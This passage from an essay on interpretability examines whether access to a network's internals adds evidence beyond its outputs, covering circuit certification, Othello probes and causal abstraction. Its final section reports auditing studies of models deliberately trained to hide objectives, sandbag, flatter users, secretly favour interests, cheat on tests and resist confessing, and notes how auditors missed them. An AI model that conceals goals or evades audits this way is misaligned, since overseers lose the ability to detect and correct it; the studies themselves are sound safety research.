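Here wₐ is the share of trials of kind a. He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. With α = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 1/α is about 3, so a D* of 0.01 requires an average of at least about 300 trials. If D* is 0, no certificate can assert the claim with probability above α, however long the experiment runs. At α = 0.05, the experimenter could do as well by ignoring the data and asserting the claim at random 5% of the time.

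In the example, the nearest rival has a rate of 90%. If the two heads really carry the answer on 94% of prompts, D* is about 0.0102 and the minimum is about 290 trials. The minimum rises to about 1,260 if the true rate is 92%, and to about 5,230 if it is 91%. Halving the gap between the true rate and the rival's rate roughly quadruples the minimum number of trials.

This matters for any quantity that can jump. He and colleagues measure the size of a circuit by the smallest set of components that passes such a threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the best single head's rate falls from 90.1% to 89.9%, the size jumps from one head to at least two, although the network has hardly changed. A claim about circuit size can therefore be correct by a margin of a whole head and still take a great deal of testing to establish.

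### Identical outputs after two steps

He and colleagues took a claim with a D* of 0 from research on consciousness. Integrated information theory, which is controversial, identifies consciousness with a quantity called φ. Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states would disappear if one cut the system into parts in the least damaging way. He and colleagues chose φ because behaviour does not determine it, and they do not try to settle whether the theory is right.

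One experiment compared two small systems of noisy on-off units. In a recurrent network, each of four units reads the other three and should switch on when an odd number of them are on. The units get this right with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. In a feed-forward chain, the first unit behaves like a coin toss, and each later unit copies the one before it with a probability of about 0.697. In both systems, the experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later, from the first unit in the network and from the third unit in the chain.

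In the network, the input reaches the output by three routes, one through each of the other units. The starting value of each other unit reaches the output by two routes and cancels out. The output therefore equals the input unless an odd number of errors occur among the four updates involved. In the chain, errors can occur in only two updates. The probability of an even number of errors is (1 + P)/2, where P is the product of 2p − 1 across these updates and p is the probability that the unit being updated is right. P is 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155 for the network and 0.394 × 0.394 ≈ 0.155 for the chain, so the output equals the input 57.8% of the time in both systems.

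Yet φ is 0.28 bits for the network and 0 for the chain. Trials that only set the input and read the output at this delay cannot establish that the network has a positive φ, however many are run. Recording one unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, even with a sensor that misreads one time in ten. Recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials.

The outputs match only at a delay of two steps. After one step, from the starting state that gives the largest difference, the output is on with a probability of 0.78 in the network and 0.30 in the chain. After three steps, the largest difference is 0.074. An observer can therefore tell the two apart by reading the output at several delays, without looking inside. He and colleagues prove that for every network of this kind and any one delay, there is a feed-forward network whose output matches at that delay,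 but they note that a different recording or intervention breaks each equivalence they constructed. The pair is therefore weaker evidence against reduction than networks D and E, which agree on every possible input.

Partial access to a network's internals can fail in the same way. In one version of the recurrent network, if the experimenter cannot record one of the four units, values of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits all fit the same one-step recordings. If two units are unrecorded, even long recordings depend only on the product of their values of 2p − 1, so values of 0.40 and 0.80 cannot be distinguished from values of 0.50 and 0.64. The experimenter can tell these cases apart by setting one of the unrecorded units directly.

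### Trained networks with equal accuracy

He and colleagues built that pair by hand, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training produces such differences. To find out, they used interchange interventions. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". If the prompt repeats Mary's name instead, the right continuation is "John". The experimenter runs the second prompt, copies the outputs of some attention heads into a run of the first, and checks whether the model now gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary". If this works on more than 90% of prompts, those heads count as carrying the answer.

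| Networks | Task | Accuracy | Smallest set that carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 recurrent networks | Whether the number of 1s so far is odd | 100% | 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture | Which name comes next | 98.9–99.8% | 3 heads in GPT-2 small, 2 in each of the others |
| Ten training runs of Pythia-160m | Which name comes next | 91–99% | 1 head in two runs, 2 in four, 3 in three, 5 in one |
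| Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters | Capitals of countries | At least 99.9% | 2 heads in the 1.5-billion model, 3 in the others |

The recurrent networks read sequences of six bits. There are only 64 such sequences, so networks with 100% accuracy give the same answer on every possible input. The Pythia runs differ only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. In one run, the best single head carries the answer on 99.4% of prompts, and in another it does so on only 23.6%.

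Circuits also change while a model trains. In the Pythia run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, while the best single head's rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads they found ranged from one to five heads and changed size between consecutive checkpoints twelve times.

Accuracy doesn't determine which components a network relies on. But the Pythia runs have different accuracies and no doubt different output probabilities, so they are not a counterexample to linear identifiability, which requires equal probabilities. Runs that use different numbers of heads may also still implement the same algorithm. Tigges and colleagues (2024), cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), followed Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training and found that individual components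 changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. The search itself could also create the difference, since *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that repeated searches in a single Pythia-160M model return largely different circuits. For the smallest circuits, He and colleagues avoid this problem by testing every head and, where necessary, all 10,296 pairs. The run with five heads is less certain, because they searched for sets of that size rather than testing them all.

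They then tried the method on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, for which nobody has a table of exact answers. Before the first live trial, they registered claims of the form "at most k heads are enough", along with a predicted range for the number of interventions each would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number fell within the predicted range for 89% of these. In a separate audit, they took five models that refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests and removed a single direction from their activations, after which the models refused at most 1.4%. Between 120 and 200 trials were enough to certify that a direction with this effect exists, which nobody could have guessed from how often the models originally refused.

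Researchers more commonly measure a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and draw their conclusion from the result. He and colleagues tried this on the GPT-2 models with 100 prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, they still accepted it 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they did so 16% of the time. Such errors are expected, because a circuit with a true success rate of 89.5% will exceed 90% in about 39% of samples of 100. Evidence from inside a network is also a finite sample, so it can mislead an auditor just as a small sample of the network's answers can.

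### Two ways to draw a skull

Counting heads does not show how well organised a computation is. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied this organisation in networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every pixel at once, and one can draw each hidden unit's activations in the same way.

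One of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. Over many generations, users arrived at a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave an equivalent architecture new random weights and trained it to draw an identical-looking skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error.

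The hidden units look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units form an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation, because the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because the network handles the two sides of the skull separately, although they follow the same pattern, and mixes unrelated features.

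Changing one weight at a time makes the contrast visible in the output. In the evolved network, one weight widens the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, the same kind of change distorts the whole picture. (Kumar and colleagues picked the sweeps that showed each network at its best, but published all of them.)

Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights together in random directions. The evolved network's skull image still varied in sensible ways, but the trained network's did not. Because this test doesn't depend on which units one looks at, it addresses the possibility that the trained network contains the same tidy features in a linearly mixed form, as networks B and C both contain the count of bits. The result fits Braun and colleagues' finding that resistance to noise in the weights favours representations that reflect the task.

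Gradient descent does not always produce such disorder. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept an evolved network's wiring, reset its adjustable weights to random values and retrained it by gradient descent. Some of its hidden units became symmetrical. They also scored networks by changing each weight slightly in turn and using a vision-language model to judge whether the picture still showed a skull. Networks they pruned by standard methods scored 0, meaning that changing any single weight ruined the picture. When they instead removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, the score rose above 0 and was highest at a particular depth. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the vision-language model's judgements are imperfect.

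### Does it matter if the output is right?

Kumar and colleagues raise the objection that if a network draws the skull correctly, it doesn't matter how it does so. They answer that a network's internal organisation affects what it can do with new inputs and how easily it can learn something else. Their paper argues for this more than it tests it. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. The model may have had separate procedures for adding different things, but the wrong answer could have other causes. The example also involves a difference in output, so it can't show that an internal difference matters when it has no effect on output.

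In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that behave alike on familiar inputs also behave alike on new ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either had properly nested brackets or had unequal numbers of opening and closing ones. A model could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. On strings with equal numbers but bad nesting, such as "())(", some models rejected nearly all and others accepted nearly all. A third, smaller group accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. This rule would have failed on many strings like those in training, so these models must have applied it only to the new kind.

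The models' internals partly predicted which rule they would apply to the new strings. In some models, an attention head picked out the positions in familiar strings where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule, and attention patterns improved predictions based on training settings alone. Li and colleagues found a similar link in 79 language models they had trained to turn statements into questions. Earlier, *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that recurrent networks with identical training settings responded differently to unfamiliar inputs, and that their activity on familiar inputs partly predicted these differences.

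These results count against predictive dispensability if the available behaviour consists of nearly perfect answers to familiar questions, but not if the whole function is available. Looking inside a model is most useful to a tester who doesn't know which inputs to try. A tester who knew the three candidate rules could identify a model's rule with two strings, because the counting rule accepts both "())(" and ")(", the nesting rule rejects both, and the first-bracket rule accepts only the first.

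The heads that predicted the nesting rule did not always help carry it out. Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. Models with one type of predictive head then became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, but models with the other, more common type became better. The same change reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Disabling a component may make no difference on familiar inputs but still make a large difference on others.

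In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with nearly the same outputs also learn at the same speed afterwards. They trained one language model on English and Korean, and another with the same architecture on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model did. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only one. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

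This is good evidence that two models can behave almost identically and still differ in a way that matters later. It doesn't quite show that they behaved the same, because two models with a tiny KL divergence can still give unlikely answers very different odds, and those odds might have revealed the leftover Korean. Lee and colleagues also didn't need to look inside the models to find that they differed, since retraining them and reading their outputs was enough. A customer could run the same test on any service that allows retraining, even if it keeps the weights private.

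In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to make a network's internals more orderly and then measured how fast it learned. They added a small second network that compresses the first network's activations and reconstructs them, and penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. With this penalty, a network trained by gradient descent produced a nearly identical picture of a butterfly but had more regular hidden units. They then trained transformers to divide whole numbers modulo 97, a task on which models often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. Without the penalty, a typical transformer fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve unseen problems. With the penalty, transformers learned to solve unseen problems about twelve times faster. This supports Kumar and colleagues only indirectly,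 because the experiment does not compare two finished networks with the same outputs. The penalty also alters the whole course of training, so the gain may not come from the more regular internals.

The reply remains correct for a network that nobody will change and that gives the right output on every input it will ever receive. Someone who only wants a picture of a skull loses nothing by using the disorganised network, and can check every pixel. For a language model, the claim that an internal difference never affects any output is a prediction about untested inputs, and the bracket experiments show that examining internals can help to judge such predictions. The experiments don't justify assuming that every internal difference is dangerous, and nobody has shown that it matters whether a Pythia model uses one head or five to choose a name.

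The reply also works only if outputs are all we care about. If integrated information theory were true, the recurrent network would be conscious to some degree and the chain would not be. That difference would matter morally even to someone who had no practical use for either.

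## Probes and interventions: whether a representation found inside is itself a construction

Someone with white-box access can observe every activation in a network, but not what the activations represent. If an auditor reports that a certain direction in a layer (a weighted sum of its activations) represents deception, the auditor has observed the activations and inferred what the direction represents. Russell's question therefore comes up again inside the network. Even if we cannot construct a definition of "represents deception" from outputs alone, we might construct one from activations, outputs and the results of interventions together.

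### Conditions for being a representation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) count a state as representing a property in a task only if the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. In one version, the subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. A simple algorithm solves this with two intermediate variables, B1 for "the shapes match" and B2 for "the faces match", and answers "yes" when B1 and B2 have the same value.

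B2 meets all three conditions. Its value depends on the faces, and the answer depends on its value. If an experimenter sets B2 to "different" while both faces are smiling, B2 misrepresents the faces and the algorithm gives the wrong answer.

Information alone cannot explain how a representation can be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person in prism glasses who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so a lack of information cannot explain the mistake. Information is also too common to be enough for representation. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but represents only the streets, because it guides only behaviour related to streets. The philosopher William Ramsey complains that machine learning researchers call practically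 anything between a network's input and output a representation.

### What a successful probe establishes

A probe tests only whether a state carries information. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an English language model with one added unit, whose activation is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe could read the subject's gender from this unit perfectly. But the unit has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model gives the same outputs as the original on every input, and setting the unit to another value doesn't change them. A probe for deception could likewise succeed on a direction that has no effect on what the model writes.

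A powerful probe may also compute the property itself rather than detect it in the network. Richens and colleagues remark that when researchers train a probe to find a world model, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. This is the usual reason for preferring linear probes, which can compute very little on their own.

### The Othello experiments

The best-known attempt to go beyond probing uses Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only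 0.01% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, and probes with a hidden layer on as few as 1.7%. Always guessing "empty" is wrong on 47%. But probes also beat guessing on a network with random weights, whose predicted moves were illegal 93% of the time. The probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only about 26% of squares for that network, because random weights preserve some information about the moves.

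Li and colleagues tested whether the trained network used its representation of the board by editing that representation. They chose a square, adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour, and then ran the next layer. Later layers partly undid the change because they drew on unedited activations, so they repeated the adjustment at each layer up to the last. When they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, the network averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edits and 0.12 with them. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

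Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property. When the squares were labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe was right on up to 99.6% of them, compared with about 75% for colours. Minsky and Papert's result on exclusive-or would explain the difference, because a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of ownership and turn. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's. Editing also became simpler, since adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors on average, or to erase it, with 0.02.

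It is harder to say whether the network represents colour or ownership. A flexible enough probe can read either, and edits based on either work about equally well. Ownership has the simpler code, and some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's. This is decent evidence for ownership, but it relies on a preference for simple codes as well as on the results of the edits.

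Later researchers found the same linear code in smaller networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports it even in a model with one layer, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) examines the question in several other language models. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. The common account, summed up in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is that the network first updates its board and then uses it to work out the legal moves, so this account must be incomplete. Editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has several ways to find the legal moves and that some don't need the full board.

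### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An experimenter who edits activations by hand may put the network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Interchange interventions, like those on the attention heads of GPT-2, reduce this risk because the new values come from another run. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that solves the matching task and is simple enough to follow by hand. Its inputs are four bits, two for the shapes and two for the faces, and its first hidden layer contains these units:

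relu(x₁ − x₂), relu(x₂ − x₁), relu(x₃ − x₄), relu(x₄ − x₃)

If the shapes match, the first two units are both 0. If not, one of them is 1. The last two units do the same for the faces, and later layers turn the four values into an answer. To test whether the first two units play the part of B1, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on a "source" input, such as 1, 0, 0, 0. The shapes differ, and the first two units have the values 1 and 0. Record these.
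2. Run it on a "base" input, such as 1, 1, 0, 1. The shapes match and the faces don't, so the answer should be "no". The four units have the values 0, 0, 0, 1.
3. Before the next layer runs, replace the first two values with the recorded ones. The layer now reads 1, 0, 0, 1.
4. Let the network finish. It answers "yes".
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. B1 becomes "different", B2 is already "different", and the algorithm also answers "yes".

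There are 256 combinations of base and source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree, and it is 100% for this network.

Causal abstraction generalises the test. It requires a mapping τ from states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables. Here τ reads B1 as "same" when the first two units are equal, does likewise for B2, and ignores the second hidden layer. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if it doesn't matter whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm:

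τ(Run(network with intervention i)) = Run(algorithm with the translation of i)

This must hold for every intervention that has a translation. The definition uses only network states, interventions and a mapping, so it seems to be exactly what someone who wants to construct representations needs.

The variables in an algorithm rarely correspond to separate groups of units in a trained network. In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues report, no groups of units corresponded to B1 and B2, but directions in a rotated version of the layer did. A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

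If we allow a change of variables, some odd circuits count as implementing an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues imagine a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It also records whether the shapes match, but never uses the record. Nothing in it seems to stand for "the faces match". But we can calculate that value from the record and the answer, and a suitable mapping makes the whole algorithm an abstraction of the circuit. To "set B1" under this mapping, the experimenter has to replace the circuit's rule for computing its answer, and so supplies the missing step. Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but grant that many people will feel it does not.

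### Mappings that fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the mapping, almost any network implements almost any algorithm for its task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, every layer keeps enough information to distinguish them, some state of each layer leads to each output, and the network solves the task and is big enough to fit the algorithm. Because each input produces its own state, a mapping can attach any labels to the states. A swap then produces a combination of labels that may correspond to no input, and the mapping can assign that combination to a state with the desired output. Whoever builds the mapping has done the computation in advance, much as Block's programmers did.

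This is close to Newman's objection, since enough distinct states and a free choice of pairing again guarantee a match. (Geiger and colleagues instead compare it to arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects run every program.) It also shows that requiring the right causes and effects is not enough to answer Newman, because here every swap has the right effect and the pairing is still artificial.

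The experiments include networks that can't do the task, which makes them even more striking than the theorem. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task like completing the sentence about Mary and John. With flexible mappings, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of a linear mapping followed the model's real performance much more closely.

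One remedy is to allow only linear mappings. This has some justification, because a network's next layer begins by taking weighted sums and so can easily use linear information. But researchers have trained small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, which a linear mapping could miss.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a mapping by its predictions for new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible mappings on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. On this view, an artificial mapping is flawed because it is useless outside the examples it was fitted to. Testing predictions seems the better remedy because it gives a reason for restricting mappings and leaves open which kind is right, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists further safeguards,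 such as intervening on several variables at once, and concludes that they reduce the risk of contrived mappings without eliminating it.

### A linear mapping can also mislead

*Parasite Features* shows that linearity is not enough either. Suppose that in the earlier language model with the idle gender unit, a different direction controls the verb. The model writes "is" when the value along that direction is negative and "are" when it is positive. A sentence about a man has a gender value of −1 and a verb value of −0.5. The same sentence about a woman has values of +1 and −0.5, and the model correctly continues both with "is".

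Suppose an experimenter swaps the component along the direction halfway between these two axes. The sentences differ by 2 on the gender axis, and the swap adds half of that difference to each axis. The man's sentence moves from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb. The verb changes because the swap turns part of the gender difference into a change on the other axis, so the experimenter seems to have found a feature that gives feminine subjects plural verbs.

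Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a "parasite feature" in Pythia-1b, an ordinary trained model with no added unit. Nobody would believe in a rule as silly as this one, so it does no harm. Their second case is more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and researchers had plausibly supposed that it represents whether to carry a one. A linear mapping found a pair of dimensions that behaved accordingly. Swapping in a "no carry" value from 18 + 11 would turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81. But deleting those two dimensions altogether left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, so it hardly needed them to add. (Other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence and not proof.)

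They also moved the activations to points across the plane defined by the two dimensions. In both parasitic cases, the prompts separated along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. Whether the subject is singular or plural is a feature the model plausibly does use, and there the prompts already lay in the regions where the model produced the matching verbs.

### Many explanations of one network

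Restricting the mapping can still leave too many candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, then looked for every explanation that met the usual standards. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers by themselves, and each could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. They also searched from the other direction, starting with only two algorithms, and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

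One unit can have two readings. The counting unit in the exclusive-or network B has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It computes "a or b" if we draw the line between 0 and 1, and "a and b" if we draw it between 1 and 2. Only "a or b" fits the rest of B. In a network with more units, several combinations of readings can fit. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

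These networks are tiny, and a function with four possible inputs offers few chances to show that an explanation is wrong. The number of explanations fell when the networks had to compute up to four gates at once, which suggests that a network with more to do has fewer possible explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models to show why.

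*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network can align with a simpler model in more than one way. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network a variable is. An auditor who deletes one direction for deception may therefore leave another in place.

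### The charge of circularity

Richens and colleagues object to how researchers use interventions as evidence for world models. Researchers usually argue that an agent has a world model if editing the supposed model changes the agent's behaviour as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that expecting such sensible responses practically assumes that the agent already has a causal model of the world. Inferring a world model from those responses therefore risks assuming the conclusion.

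The objection is weaker against the Othello experiments than it may seem. The experimenters tested whether the edited network would play legal moves on the altered board by counting its errors. It could have kept playing for the old board or produced nonsense. They had also trained their probes only to read boards from unedited runs, so the success of the edits confirmed a new prediction.

Distributed alignment search is more open to the objection that it constructs the representation it finds, because researchers select the mapping for the effects that swaps under it produce, then cite those effects as evidence for it. Testing on fresh examples helps, but parasite features also pass that test when the fresh examples resemble the old ones. A kind of experiment not used in the search, such as deleting the dimensions it identified, provides more convincing evidence.

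### Summaries or hypotheses

MacCorquodale and Meehl's distinction between intervening variables and hypothetical constructs applies to all these findings. Read as a summary, "the network represents this disc as mine" means that the activations have a high value along a certain direction, that this value matches the true owner in ordinary games, and that changing the value alters the predicted moves as flipping the disc would. An experimenter can check each part. If two readings imply the same result for every intervention, a defender of summaries can treat the choice between them as one of Quine's don't-cares. Parasite features are not a problem for this view either, because the experiments that exposed them were also interventions, and the summary can include their results.

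There is also a practical argument for this view. Méloux and colleagues recall a dispute over distributed alignment search. Makelov's group argued that the method produced illusions, because its swaps could act through normally dormant pathways. Wu's group replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who only wants to steer a model.

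One reason to treat claims about representations as hypotheses is that, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers usually want an explanation to cover behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces, and we conclude that the child represents sameness. We then expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails, our claim was wrong, or at least too broad, but a summary of the earlier results would still be true.

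Misrepresentation is another difficulty for summaries. Imagine a network that follows the matching algorithm except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair. But a perfectly accurate summary would replace "the faces match" with "the faces match or are this particular pair", and by that standard the network made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm to one that fits more exactly. The results of interventions do not determine which algorithm we should prefer.

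On balance, these claims are better read as hypotheses, because anyone who relies on them is relying on cases that nobody has tried. Unlike gas particles, which were something beyond the measurements of pressure and volume, the results of every possible intervention on a network are already fixed by its weights, and an experimenter who doubts a prediction can run the intervention. The hypothesis is that a short description fits this enormous set of results, much as "glider" fits the changing cells in Dennett's example. Much of what is hypothesized can therefore be a construction from white-box facts, though not from outputs alone. The weights do not determine, however, which mappings are acceptable or which departures from the algorithm count as errors.

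If someone claims that a direction represents deception, an auditor should ask what the claim predicts for prompts and interventions that were not used to find the direction.

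## Auditing trials that compare access to outputs with access to internals

Researchers can measure whether seeing a model's internals helps auditors predict its behaviour. They train a model to have a particular property without telling the auditors what it is. They give some auditors only the model's answers and others its internals as well, then count how many in each group find the property. Such a trial tests predictive dispensability, always with a finite sample of the model's answers. If the auditors with access to the internals do better, the sample alone was not enough for these auditors. If they do no better, the internals may be dispensable, or the auditors may have used them badly.

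### Auditing games

Researchers call these trials auditing games, and they call a model with a planted property a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In the best-known game, run in 2025, four human teams audited a language model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which are networks that score a model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had also learned to conceal this objective.

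*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. One of their techniques used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers label each feature with a short description, and an auditor can then look up which features are active. But the teams also used other techniques, so the result doesn't show how many would have succeeded using only the model's answers.

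Four teams are too few to measure how much a tool helps, and nobody can play the same game again once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. Researchers can then test whether a tool raises an agent's success rate over many attempts. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Success therefore depends heavily on the auditor as well as on what the auditor can access.

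In another game, the auditors did badly with both kinds of access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether a team could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Two of the five models were sandbagging. The auditors classified one model correctly using black-box techniques and probes for deception, and two when they could also fine-tune the models (train them further). Guessing at random would get 2.5 right on average. Sparse autoencoders and other probes looked promising afterwards, but by then the investigators knew which models were sandbagging, so Taylor and colleagues rightly don't count this as strong evidence that the techniques would have helped the auditors win.

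### What helps an automated auditor

AuditBench is a much larger trial, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, flattering every user, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, two on demonstrations of it and two on documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for one model in each pair and a stronger one for the other.

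The auditor was an AI agent that could hold ordinary conversations with the model and sometimes had one extra tool. A run counted as a success if one of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best extra tools were black-box ones. One makes the model continue a piece of raw text outside the chat format, another makes it write the user's next message, and a third forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. These tools made no difference when the agent had to think of its own prompts. When a second model generated a wide variety of prompts, the success rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. An ordinary chat window allows none of these inputs, so the tools work by letting the auditor observe behaviour on a wider range of inputs. For example, the default agent rarely noticed the favouritism towards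 Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and in one training configuration it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

The effect of white-box tools varied with how the models had been trained. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the average success rate was 46.9% with the five white-box tools and 40.2% without them. For models that had learned from demonstrations and had the milder training, the tools changed the rate by less than one percentage point. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 4 points.

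One of the more useful white-box tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One model in the first group was biased against the regulation of AI, and the default agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found the bias in 8 runs, because features related to regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. It found the bias in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Access to internals helped the agent find a bias it usually missed through conversation alone, but better questions would have helped at least as much.

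Extra information can make an auditor less successful, although a perfect reasoner could simply ignore it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agents often followed false leads or failed to interpret what they saw. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Agents also misread evidence from outputs. Similarly, when Anthropic tested its own auditing procedure on three models trained to commit sabotage, its automated auditor alone identified only one. A person identified the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations. AuditBench therefore measures how well a particular agent uses each tool, and the agent may use much less information than the tool provides.

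### A limit on what internals can add

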